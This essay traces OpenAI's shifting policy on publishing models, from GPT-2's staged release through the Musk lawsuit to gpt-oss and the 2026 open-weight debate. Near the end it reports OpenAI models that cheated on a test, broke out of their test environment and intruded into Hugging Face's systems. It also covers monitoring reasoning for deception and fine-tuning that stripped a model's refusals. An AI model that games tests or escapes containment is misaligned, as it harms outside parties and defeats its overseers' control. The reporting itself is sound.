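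Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. According to the Fletcher School, Microsoft received a capped share of future profits but no seat on the non-profit's board, and its investment had passed $13 billion by 2024.

### GPT-2, an experiment in holding back

GPT-2 was the first model that OpenAI withheld on safety grounds. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, shortly before creating its for-profit company. It was a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It could continue an opening for a page or more in a matching style, though it made mistakes such as describing fires that burned under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training data.

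In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It cited its Charter's statement that safety concerns would reduce publishing. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

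OpenAI feared that ordinary wrongdoers might misuse GPT-2. Nobody there suggested that the model might pursue its own goals or improve itself, so the decision had little to do with the danger Alexander and Bostrom had written about. OpenAI presented the decision partly as practice for later models that might need more caution.

OpenAI had originally declined to release the full model, as MIT Technology Review noted. In May, it switched to a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions while it watched for misuse. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University tested how convincing the three larger versions were.

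| Released in 2019 | Size (number of weights) | Average credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain that appears in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report on the whole experiment. Each model wrote 300 news stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none said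 they thought a machine had written the story.

In an earlier test, a person had picked out the best samples, much as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. That result made OpenAI more cautious, but the later test made it more willing to release the largest model, because people found its output hardly more credible than that of a version already public.

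A second group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and produced fairly consistent propaganda. This showed that a motivated group could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but not that it would prefer doing so to writing its own.

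GPT-2's writing was difficult to detect reliably. A simple program that looked at words and pairs of words could tell it from human writing 88 percent of the time for the smallest model and 74 percent for the largest, where guessing would be right half the time. OpenAI built a better detector that was right about 95 percent of the time on the largest model, but warned that even this was too low to rely on. If 10,000 of a website's million posts were machine-written, a detector that was right about 95 percent of the time on either kind of post would catch 9,500 of those but also flag 49,500 written by people. About five out of six flagged posts would then be human-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, which OpenAI thought a working system might need, about one in eleven flagged posts would be human-written.

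### Whether the delay achieved anything

OpenAI knew that other researchers could build their own GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that they could. Nvidia had trained a model of the same type more than five times as large. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, larger models were already public, and it said it was completing its staged release mainly to give the field a test case.

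OpenAI had also been watching websites and forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues reported finding talk of misuse but no significant action. Those discussing it showed little technical understanding, and most seemed to have become interested through news coverage of OpenAI's announcement. The researchers acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals would be much harder to observe. They concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or moderate skills, since the most capable can build a model themselves.

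This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. If GPT-2 was not useful for disinformation, nobody would have misused it even with an immediate release. The lack of misuse after November suggests that it was not useful, and Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry had obviously been "misplaced". But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and delaying an experimental model by nine months did the public little harm.

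The process had a flaw that matters more for later models. OpenAI chose the outside researchers, and its standard agreement required them to submit papers to the company 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could withhold approval, but only for safety reasons. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that researchers would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering. Staged release also requires good security. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI, a start-up, opened its image generator to users in 2022 before releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

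Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The charge was common enough that KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, set out to discuss it alongside the research. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully verify or repeat the results. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI* asked the laboratory to release everything, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake text had never been easier to make and that people had never depended more on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) argued for release but did not claim to know whether it was right.

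OpenAI had a reason to want attention, because by early March it was discussing an investment of several billion dollars. But a publicity stunt would not have required nine months of studies, partnerships and legal agreements, or the eventual release of the full model. The announcement may well have been both sincere and useful for raising money. Its best-documented side effect was interest from the kind of people OpenAI was worried about.

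### GPT-3, for sale but not for download

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. The paper gave the model's size and design, the mix of training data and the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI did not release the weights. In June it began letting selected customers send text to the model and receive its answers through an online interface, for which it would charge.

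OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of releasing it. The income would help pay for its research. Few organisations could run such a large model, so an interface would make it available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the interface, but it could not recall weights once people had downloaded them.

The second reason was a fair objection to the idea that downloading GPT-3 would put people on an equal footing. Its 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several times the memory of the largest graphics processor then on sale. A small company could afford to send GPT-3 questions but not to run it, though renting the model left the company dependent on OpenAI.

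The third reason was also sound, but it is in some tension with what OpenAI had learned from GPT-2. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that someone would eventually build a public interface for producing text in bulk. They called this a "substantial threat" because easy tools let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI now built such an interface itself, though it could at least vet its customers and monitor their use, which an anonymous website might not do.

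In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let it use the underlying model in its own products while everyone else had only the interface. Apart from Microsoft's payment, nothing in OpenAI's three reasons for the interface explains why one large company should have this privilege. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

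The paper had explained so much that others could build similar models. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, trained a model of the same size and gave researchers access to the weights. BigScience, an international group of researchers, released BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, for almost anyone to download. OpenAI also continued to release some of its work, including the weights and code of Whisper, a speech recogniser, in September 2022.

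### GPT-4 and the end of publishing the science

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, which rivals were hurrying to match. The technical report gave the model's scores on many tests, including a simulated bar exam, and described its risks at length. It gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, training data or training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

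With GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI had withheld the finished models but published most of the method for building them. It now withheld the method as well. Alexander and Bostrom had worried about sharing this kind of information, and Google would have liked to know it.

The report's section on risks shows that OpenAI took the racing argument seriously by this time. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition would lower safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. Partly for this reason, it had spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch. It had also asked skilled forecasters how the launch might affect competitors. They thought that waiting another six months and announcing the launch more quietly would reduce the risk, but OpenAI chose not to wait.

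The day after the launch, The Verge, a technology news site, asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," he said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it did not make sense to release it openly, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. He considered competition the more important of the two reasons in the GPT-4 report at the time, because GPT-4 had been hard to build and many companies wanted to do the same. Safety, the other reason, was "not yet as salient", but he said it would become so as models grew able to do great harm.

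The confession is odd, given what he had written privately in January 2016. He may have meant that even early sharing was a mistake, which he had not believed at the time. Or he may have been disowning the promise the public thought OpenAI had made, which always went further than his own view.

Musk had meanwhile decided that OpenAI had broken its promise to him. In October 2022 he texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion after he had provided almost all of its early funding, and called it "a bait and switch". Altman agreed that it "feels bad" but said OpenAI had seen no alternative given the capital it needed. In February 2023 Musk complained publicly that he had intended OpenAI to be an open-source non-profit that would counterbalance Google, but that it had become a closed company seeking maximum profit and effectively controlled by Microsoft.

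The description was largely accurate, although the non-profit's board still had legal control. Musk's claim to have been deceived is weaker. He had answered "Yup" when Sutskever proposed to share less, had approved the Charter's warning about publishing, and had tried to run a for-profit OpenAI himself. When Altman sent him the plan for the capped-profit company, he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. Still, he could consistently accept some secrecy for safety and a company under his own control while objecting to commercial secrecy and dependence on Microsoft. He had disliked Microsoft's involvement since 2016, when the terms of a proposed computing deal made him feel "nauseous".

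### Why OpenAI closed

Cost best explains why OpenAI became a company. The founders discussed it privately for two years before they acted, when they had nothing to gain by exaggerating it to one another. But expensive research doesn't have to be secret. Google and Facebook spent far more and kept publishing because they earned their money from advertising. OpenAI had only its models to sell, so once it needed investors, it had a reason to keep them secret.

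Fear of misuse explains well why OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. The company had no product to protect in 2019, and it released the model once the danger seemed small. Fear of misuse also partly explains why OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an interface. That explanation is less convincing after the summer of 2022, when anyone could download BLOOM, a model of similar size, though GPT-3 was generally better. It hardly explains why OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design, since a spammer who knew how many weights the model had could not have afforded to train a copy.

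It is harder to judge how much the critics persuaded OpenAI. Their reasoning appears too consistently over seven years, in Sutskever's private email, the Charter and the GPT-4 report, to dismiss as insincere. Yet OpenAI withheld things in nearly the opposite order to the one the argument recommends. Alexander and Bostrom saw the main danger in methods that would help a careless developer build something much stronger later. OpenAI held back the weights of GPT-2, a weak model that would soon be obsolete, and the next year published a detailed account of how to get far better results by making such a model a hundred times larger. Someone who mainly feared a race would have worried more about publishing that account than about releasing the weights.

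Commercial advantage fits the later steps best. OpenAI stopped publishing its methods when it had a popular product and strong competitors, and Sutskever himself ranked competition above safety as a reason. Mladenovic and colleagues' model would also predict this, since a developer has less reason to share once it has caught up. Whisper's release fits as well, because Whisper was a useful tool outside OpenAI's main business. But its release is also consistent with safety concerns, since it was less dangerous than a large language model.

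OpenAI's safety and profit motives for secrecy about GPT-4 cannot be separated, because hiding a method from Google also hides it from Dr. Amoral. Bostrom foresaw this problem in 2016, when he warned that AI might become dangerous and valuable at the same time. Decisions in which safety and profit conflicted would be better evidence of motive. OpenAI made two such decisions about GPT-4. It tested the model for six months before launch, which suggests that it would give up some revenue for safety, and it declined to wait another six months.

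## The founding promise in court and the return to open weights, 2024–2026

In February 2024 Musk took his complaint about OpenAI's secrecy to California state court. He later dropped that case and brought a new one in federal court, adding Microsoft as a defendant, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. In the first suit he alleged that the founders had agreed in 2015 to make OpenAI a non-profit and to keep its technology open source unless safety required otherwise. He asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research and technology available to the public.

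According to Musk, the promise allowed OpenAI to keep secrets for safety but not for profit. GPT-4 was a good example for him because OpenAI had cited competition as well as safety as reasons for hiding its design. But the founders had never signed such an agreement, so he had to infer it from emails and from the certificate of incorporation, which committed OpenAI to open-sourcing technology only "when applicable".

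OpenAI replied in March 2024 that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and published the January 2016 emails as proof. It also said it was benefiting the public without publishing its best models. By its own figures, hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its product, Albania was using its tools to join the European Union up to five and a half years sooner, and a charity had cut the cost of advising farmers in Kenya and India by 99 percent. These figures measure openness as Sutskever had defined it in 2016, by how many people benefit.

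### What the founders told the jury

By the time the federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, the case was mainly about charity law. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. Openness mattered to the case only if it was part of the purpose for which he had donated $38 million. He sought damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure, none of which would have required OpenAI to publish a model.

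The two sides' lawyers disagreed about that purpose from the start, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported. Steven Molo, for Musk, described OpenAI as a charity for "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence" and said it was no longer open source after its 2022 deal with Microsoft. William Savitt, for OpenAI, said there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything or remain a non-profit forever.

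The documents are better evidence of a general intention than of a definite rule. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes a 2015 message in which Altman told Musk he planned a non-profit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it "widely to humanity". A laboratory could distribute AI widely by giving away its models or by selling cheap subscriptions.

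Savitt also confronted Musk with emails in which the other founders discussed closing OpenAI's technology at some point or making money from it. Musk answered that Altman and others had reassured him, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits*. He said he hadn't sued earlier because suspecting that someone might steal your car is different from knowing that they have.

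Musk talked more about control than secrecy when he explained what had alarmed him. Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked the court, "do you really want Microsoft controlling artificial general intelligence?" Altman replied in his own testimony that Microsoft could sell only what OpenAI chose to sell, and that if OpenAI held back some research for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get it either.

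The other founders accused Musk of wanting the kind of control over AI that he feared others would have. Altman said they had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He recalled a "hair-raising" moment when they asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, also reported Sutskever's testimony that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive". Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first goal. Sutskever said there had never been a promise about what OpenAI would be (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

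Brockman wrote in his private notes in November 2017 that he and Sutskever could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because if they set up a company three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints this entry and others as evidence that nobody deceived Musk. The extracts cover ownership, fundraising and Tesla at length but do not mention whether OpenAI would keep publishing its research. OpenAI chose the extracts, so they may give a false impression, but they fit Brockman's earlier statement on Reddit that everything except the mission was a tactic. On that view, the founders could change their policy on openness without breaking a promise.

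In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, as a for-profit if he believed that AGI required an open-source non-profit. The question is a fair challenge to his sincerity but has no bearing on what Altman told him in 2015. KTVU's *Live updates* also reported that OpenAI said it dropped the words "open source" from its certificate in 2022 because openness would speed up its competitors. A developer could give that reason out of caution or greed.

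### Testimony about racing, and a verdict about dates

Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as their AI expert, at $5,000 an hour. He told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead. He thought this "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. PC Gamer quoted him as testifying that leaders in the field, including at Google DeepMind, felt they were in a race they couldn't pull out of.

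Russell's testimony supports both the fear of monopoly that OpenAI's founders had in 2015, if the leader's advantage keeps growing, and their critics' fear of haste, if nobody can leave the race. It does not settle whether sharing would make matters better or worse. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) pointed out that the testimony also did little for Musk's legal case, because it did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular founding commitment.

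Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described how fear that the wrong people will build AGI first can start a race. When Musk left in February 2018, he told the staff that he would pursue AGI elsewhere. Achiam's understanding was that Musk wanted to build it very fast because he worried about what others would do if they got it first. Achiam objected in front of everyone that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy. Achiam was not a neutral witness, because his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million when he told this story.

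The court never examined whether openness makes AI more or less dangerous. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from presenting evidence about AI safety and would not let them answer jurors' questions about it. She said the trial concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits. Neither they nor the judge decided whether a charitable trust had existed, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether OpenAI had ever owed anyone open-source technology.

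Musk said he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because the date his time to sue ran out was a question of fact. If he won, another court might still have to decide what the founders had promised.

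### OpenAI releases weights again

While the lawsuit was under way, OpenAI became somewhat more open. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that was much cheaper to run than its American rivals. Shortly afterwards a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would release weights too. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

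Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had said that OpenAI was "flat out" wrong to share its research. Altman, however, was answering a question about weights rather than research, and Sutskever had left the company between the two statements. A laboratory can release a model without explaining how to build the next one, and OpenAI now did roughly that.

OpenAI first explained its plan by citing customer demand. In a statement quoted by Willison, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said start-ups and developers had asked for models they could retrain for special tasks, run on their own machines and use without sending their data elsewhere. He did not mention the concentration of power. OpenAI postponed the release in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

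On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models, on tests of reasoning. The larger model could run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needed only 16 gigabytes, about as much as a good laptop has. Both came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, much like the terms Altman offered in 2015, lets anyone use, change and sell the software without publishing the changes.

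OpenAI also disclosed details about these models that it had kept secret for GPT-4. The larger one has 117 billion weights in 36 layers, and training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4.2 million, an expense that anyone who downloads the weights avoids. But OpenAI kept secret the training data, much of the training method, and the weights of its stronger models. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, quoted the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that OpenAI had deliberately built the models from publicly known components. It could therefore describe their design without telling its rivals anything new.

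Reasoning models like gpt-oss write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception. A model trained to make its reasoning look good may learn to hide what it is doing. To help safety research, OpenAI did not train the reasoning of gpt-oss in this way, and it hoped outside researchers would use the models to develop their own monitoring methods. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems.

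Before the release, OpenAI tested what a hostile user might do with the larger model. It retrained the model on biology and cybersecurity so that it no longer refused dangerous requests. The retrained model still did not reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in either field. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), at least one existing open model nearly matched the retrained model on most of the biology tests.

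This answered Levy's question about Dr. Evil better than Altman had in 2015, because OpenAI now tried to find out what a malicious user could do with a particular model before releasing it. The process also resembled the board approval for dangerous releases that Altman had proposed in November 2015.

The comparison with existing models is weaker evidence than the fixed limit. If twenty releases in a row each make open models 3 percent more useful to an attacker, the models end up 81 percent more useful, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little. A fixed limit prevents this if developers keep to it. But OpenAI set its own limit, and nobody could make another company adopt it.

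The new strategy has remained limited. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the same models for classifying harmful content. OpenAI's release page for 22 September to 4 November 2026 lists several GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open-weight model. OpenAI releases weights when it has stronger models to sell, as one would expect from Mladenovic and colleagues' model of competition.

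### The 2015 argument, rewritten for a large company

On 26 April 2026, the day before the trial began, Altman warned again in *Our principles* against concentrated power. He wrote that in future either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and he thought the second was much better. The worry is the same as in 2015, but each of the four premises behind OpenAI's founding has changed.

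The founders had argued that AI was coming whether or not they built it. In 2026 Altman did not repeat this argument. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". If developers can wait for a solution, they at least partly control the pace of AI.

In 2015 the danger was that Google alone would hold advanced AI. Altman now saw the danger in a handful of companies, which must include OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion. He proposed that democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about AI. This would be a real check on OpenAI, but he did not name a body to make the decisions or describe how it could overrule the company.

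The founders had also hoped that many AIs of similar strength would keep a bad one in check. Altman replaced this hope with "resilience", meaning defences that society prepares in advance. For example, if AI made it easier to create a new disease, society would need countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and he promised money from OpenAI's charitable foundation towards such work. This improves on his answer to Levy, which relied on good AIs alone, but it still depends on building the defences in time.

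The largest change concerns free release, which was supposed to put people on an equal footing. Altman now wanted to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" through easy-to-use products with plenty of computing power. As with GPT-3, such products are more useful to most people than a downloadable model, but they only let people use the AI while the provider keeps control of it.

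Altman also reserved the right to change course. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", and promised to be transparent about when and why its principles changed. That is reasonable if the risks are as serious as he thinks, but it means OpenAI decides how much access people get. Bostrom's 2016 objection still applies, because OpenAI is not committed to a policy it can reverse. Altman sounded less willing to make the trade that summer. In remarks quoted by TechRadar, he criticised people who are so nervous about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

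### Konwinski's case that concentration is unsafe

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) criticized access to AI on a provider's terms. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, accepted that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he understood why people who fear this want to keep AI in few hands. But he thought they had not adequately considered the danger of doing so.

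Konwinski's example was an Anthropic policy that allowed its product to give worse answers, without telling them, to users who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Konwinski was less troubled by the policy than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it. He wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he described the leaders of the big laboratories as thoughtful people.

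He then argued that concentration makes AI less safe. He wrote that "safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge one another's assumptions. If a few secretive companies hold the best models and the largest computers, most of the people who might notice a mistake cannot look for it. Kantrowitz had made a similar argument about military secrecy in 1989.

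Medicine and aviation could learn from their mistakes because most people survived them. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. Alexander objected to openness because the first serious mistake with a superhuman AI might leave no chance to learn from it, in which case scrutiny helps only if it comes before anyone runs the system. Konwinski's argument works well for the many faults that appear in weaker models. It also works for dangerous models if independent experts can examine them without everyone getting a copy.

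His proposal leaves room for that, since he rejected "openness at all costs". He wanted a research commons, where scientists from universities, companies and public institutions would share frontier models and enough computers to study them. Governments, charities and companies would pay for it. He conceded that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hoped that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas those laboratories overlook.

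The plan is close to what OpenAI announced in 2015, a leading research institution that would put the public interest before profit. OpenAI stopped relying on donations because it could not raise enough, and Konwinski says training a new frontier model now costs billions. A commons would need much less money to study other people's models, but if it built its own, it would face the pressures that turned OpenAI into a company.

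### The open letter of July 2026

Three weeks later, much of the technology industry took up the argument against concentration. A Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that nearly matched the best American ones, and some officials in Washington were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July Brockman told journalists, "We really believe in access", but did not directly oppose a ban.

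The next day Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter against restrictions, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined later, over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed. They included SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, so both sides of the trial now supported open weights.

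The signatories first made an economic argument. They said open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and let customers switch suppliers without losing what they have built. The resulting competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". This resembles OpenAI's original case, but it is about a company having enough market power to overcharge its customers. The founders in 2015 were afraid that a company could use AI to dominate everyone.

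The signatories also argued that openness makes AI safer. They admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they said closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. They also argued that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run themselves.

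An incident that month gave this last point some support. OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test broke out of their isolated test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Keeping the models' weights closed had not prevented the attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse it, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so the company used open models on its own computers. But the case also shows what some of the strongest models may do when their developer's safeguards fail, and public release would let far more people run such models with weaker safeguards or none.

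The letter's signatories did not discuss misalignment, a large omission for anyone concerned with the older dispute. They compared open weights with open-source software, as Goertzel had in 2016, but nobody can make every owner of a faulty model replace it.

The signatories' interests also help explain their support. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. OpenAI had less to gain, since it earns money from closed models and cheap open ones could force down its prices. But signing required little of OpenAI, because the letter does not commit any signatory to releasing a model. It asks the government not to restrict open weights and to help researchers get computing power.

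### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused it of protecting its business from free competitors. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that makes open models, wrote in a post quoted by The Next Web that the absentees were far more interesting than the signatories.

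Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than America's and use it for conquest or repression. It made no difference to him whether such a model was open, and he thought the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. His second fear was misuse and misalignment. Open weights may carry more risk here, he wrote, because their developer cannot monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals.

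He proposed instead that America stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. He also proposed that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be required to pass safety tests before release. The letter's signatories had defended distillation as an ordinary technique, though they accepted legal action against its unlawful use. Distillation complicates the choice between access and openness, since a company that sells its model's answers also gives customers material for building a competitor.

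Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but disagreed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. Bostrom had based much of his case against a world of many independent actors on the same possibility. Amodei did not claim to know that attackers would have the advantage, and wanted each model tested to settle the matter.

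His commercial interest is real, but the accusation that he wanted to ban competitors does not fit what he proposed. Mandatory testing could still affect open weights more than closed models. A company that sells access may pass by showing that its filters catch dangerous requests, while one that releases weights has to show that its model is safe even after an attacker has removed the safeguards and retrained it, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss. That may be impossible for a very capable model, in which case the test would amount to a ban on releasing its weights. Whether this is a fault depends on how dangerous the model is, which the test is supposed to determine.

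Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Meanwhile, on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, lists Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the spread of open weights in the same week that its chief scientist asked for a way to slow the frontier down. The two positions are compatible as long as open models stay well behind the best closed ones. If open models catch up, any agreement to slow down will have to include many more developers.

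## Whether sharing AI sped up the race

The critics of 2015 and 2016 predicted that shared work would give more people capable AI, that this would shrink the leading developer's lead, and that a developer with a short lead would take less care. Any one of these predictions could be wrong even if the others were right. For instance, companies might copy a method so late that the leader keeps its lead, or a leader might test just as thoroughly with a rival close behind.

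### What would count as evidence

The spread of capability is the easiest step to check, because researchers usually state whose work they built on. It is much harder to tell when they would have reached the same results without that work. Comparing periods can help show the effect on leads. The largest laboratories published less after about 2022, so if publication had kept them close together, the gaps between them should have grown since. Safety effort is the hardest to observe. The best evidence would be a company's decision to shorten a test because a rival was close, but companies rarely publish such decisions.

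Evidence of this kind cannot show what would have happened without sharing, because there is only one history to examine. If Google had kept its best ideas to itself in 2017, AI might have advanced more slowly. But a university might have published the same ideas a year later, or Google's employees might have taken them to competitors.

### Rivals' use of published work

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for neural networks in which each word of a text can draw directly on every other word. Older designs read one word after another, but a transformer can process a whole passage at once, which makes it well suited to training on many chips. Sutskever said in 2023 that he saw the paper's importance the day after it appeared. OpenAI released its first GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", a year after the paper. Nearly every leading language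 model since then has used the design.

"Attention Is All You Need" is about as clear a case as there is of sharing that helped a competitor, because it gave OpenAI, Google's most ambitious rival, the basis of ChatGPT. OpenAI's founders had wanted this kind of result, since Google's habit of publishing helped prevent it from having advanced AI to itself. It is uncertain how much time the paper saved OpenAI. Researchers had used its main ingredient, attention, in translation programs since 2014, so somebody else might have made the same advance. All eight authors had left Google by the end of 2023, most of them for start-ups, and would have taken the method with them if Google had kept it secret.

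*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins its timeline of open-weight models with Meta's Llama, from February 2023. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, but within days someone had posted them publicly online. In March a Stanford team retrained the smallest version on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written, and got a passable chatbot for less than $600. That chatbot was far from the best. Llama's design mattered more, because companies with much more computing power adopted it. DeepSeek wrote in January 2024 that its first language model largely followed Llama.

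DeepSeek in turn released the weights of R1 in January 2025 and explained its training method, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. That July Moonshot released Kimi K2, whose design was close to that of the DeepSeek model underlying R1. A year later Moonshot's next major model, K3, set off the debate in Washington about banning Chinese open weights. Meta had therefore used something Google published, DeepSeek something Meta published, and Moonshot something DeepSeek published.

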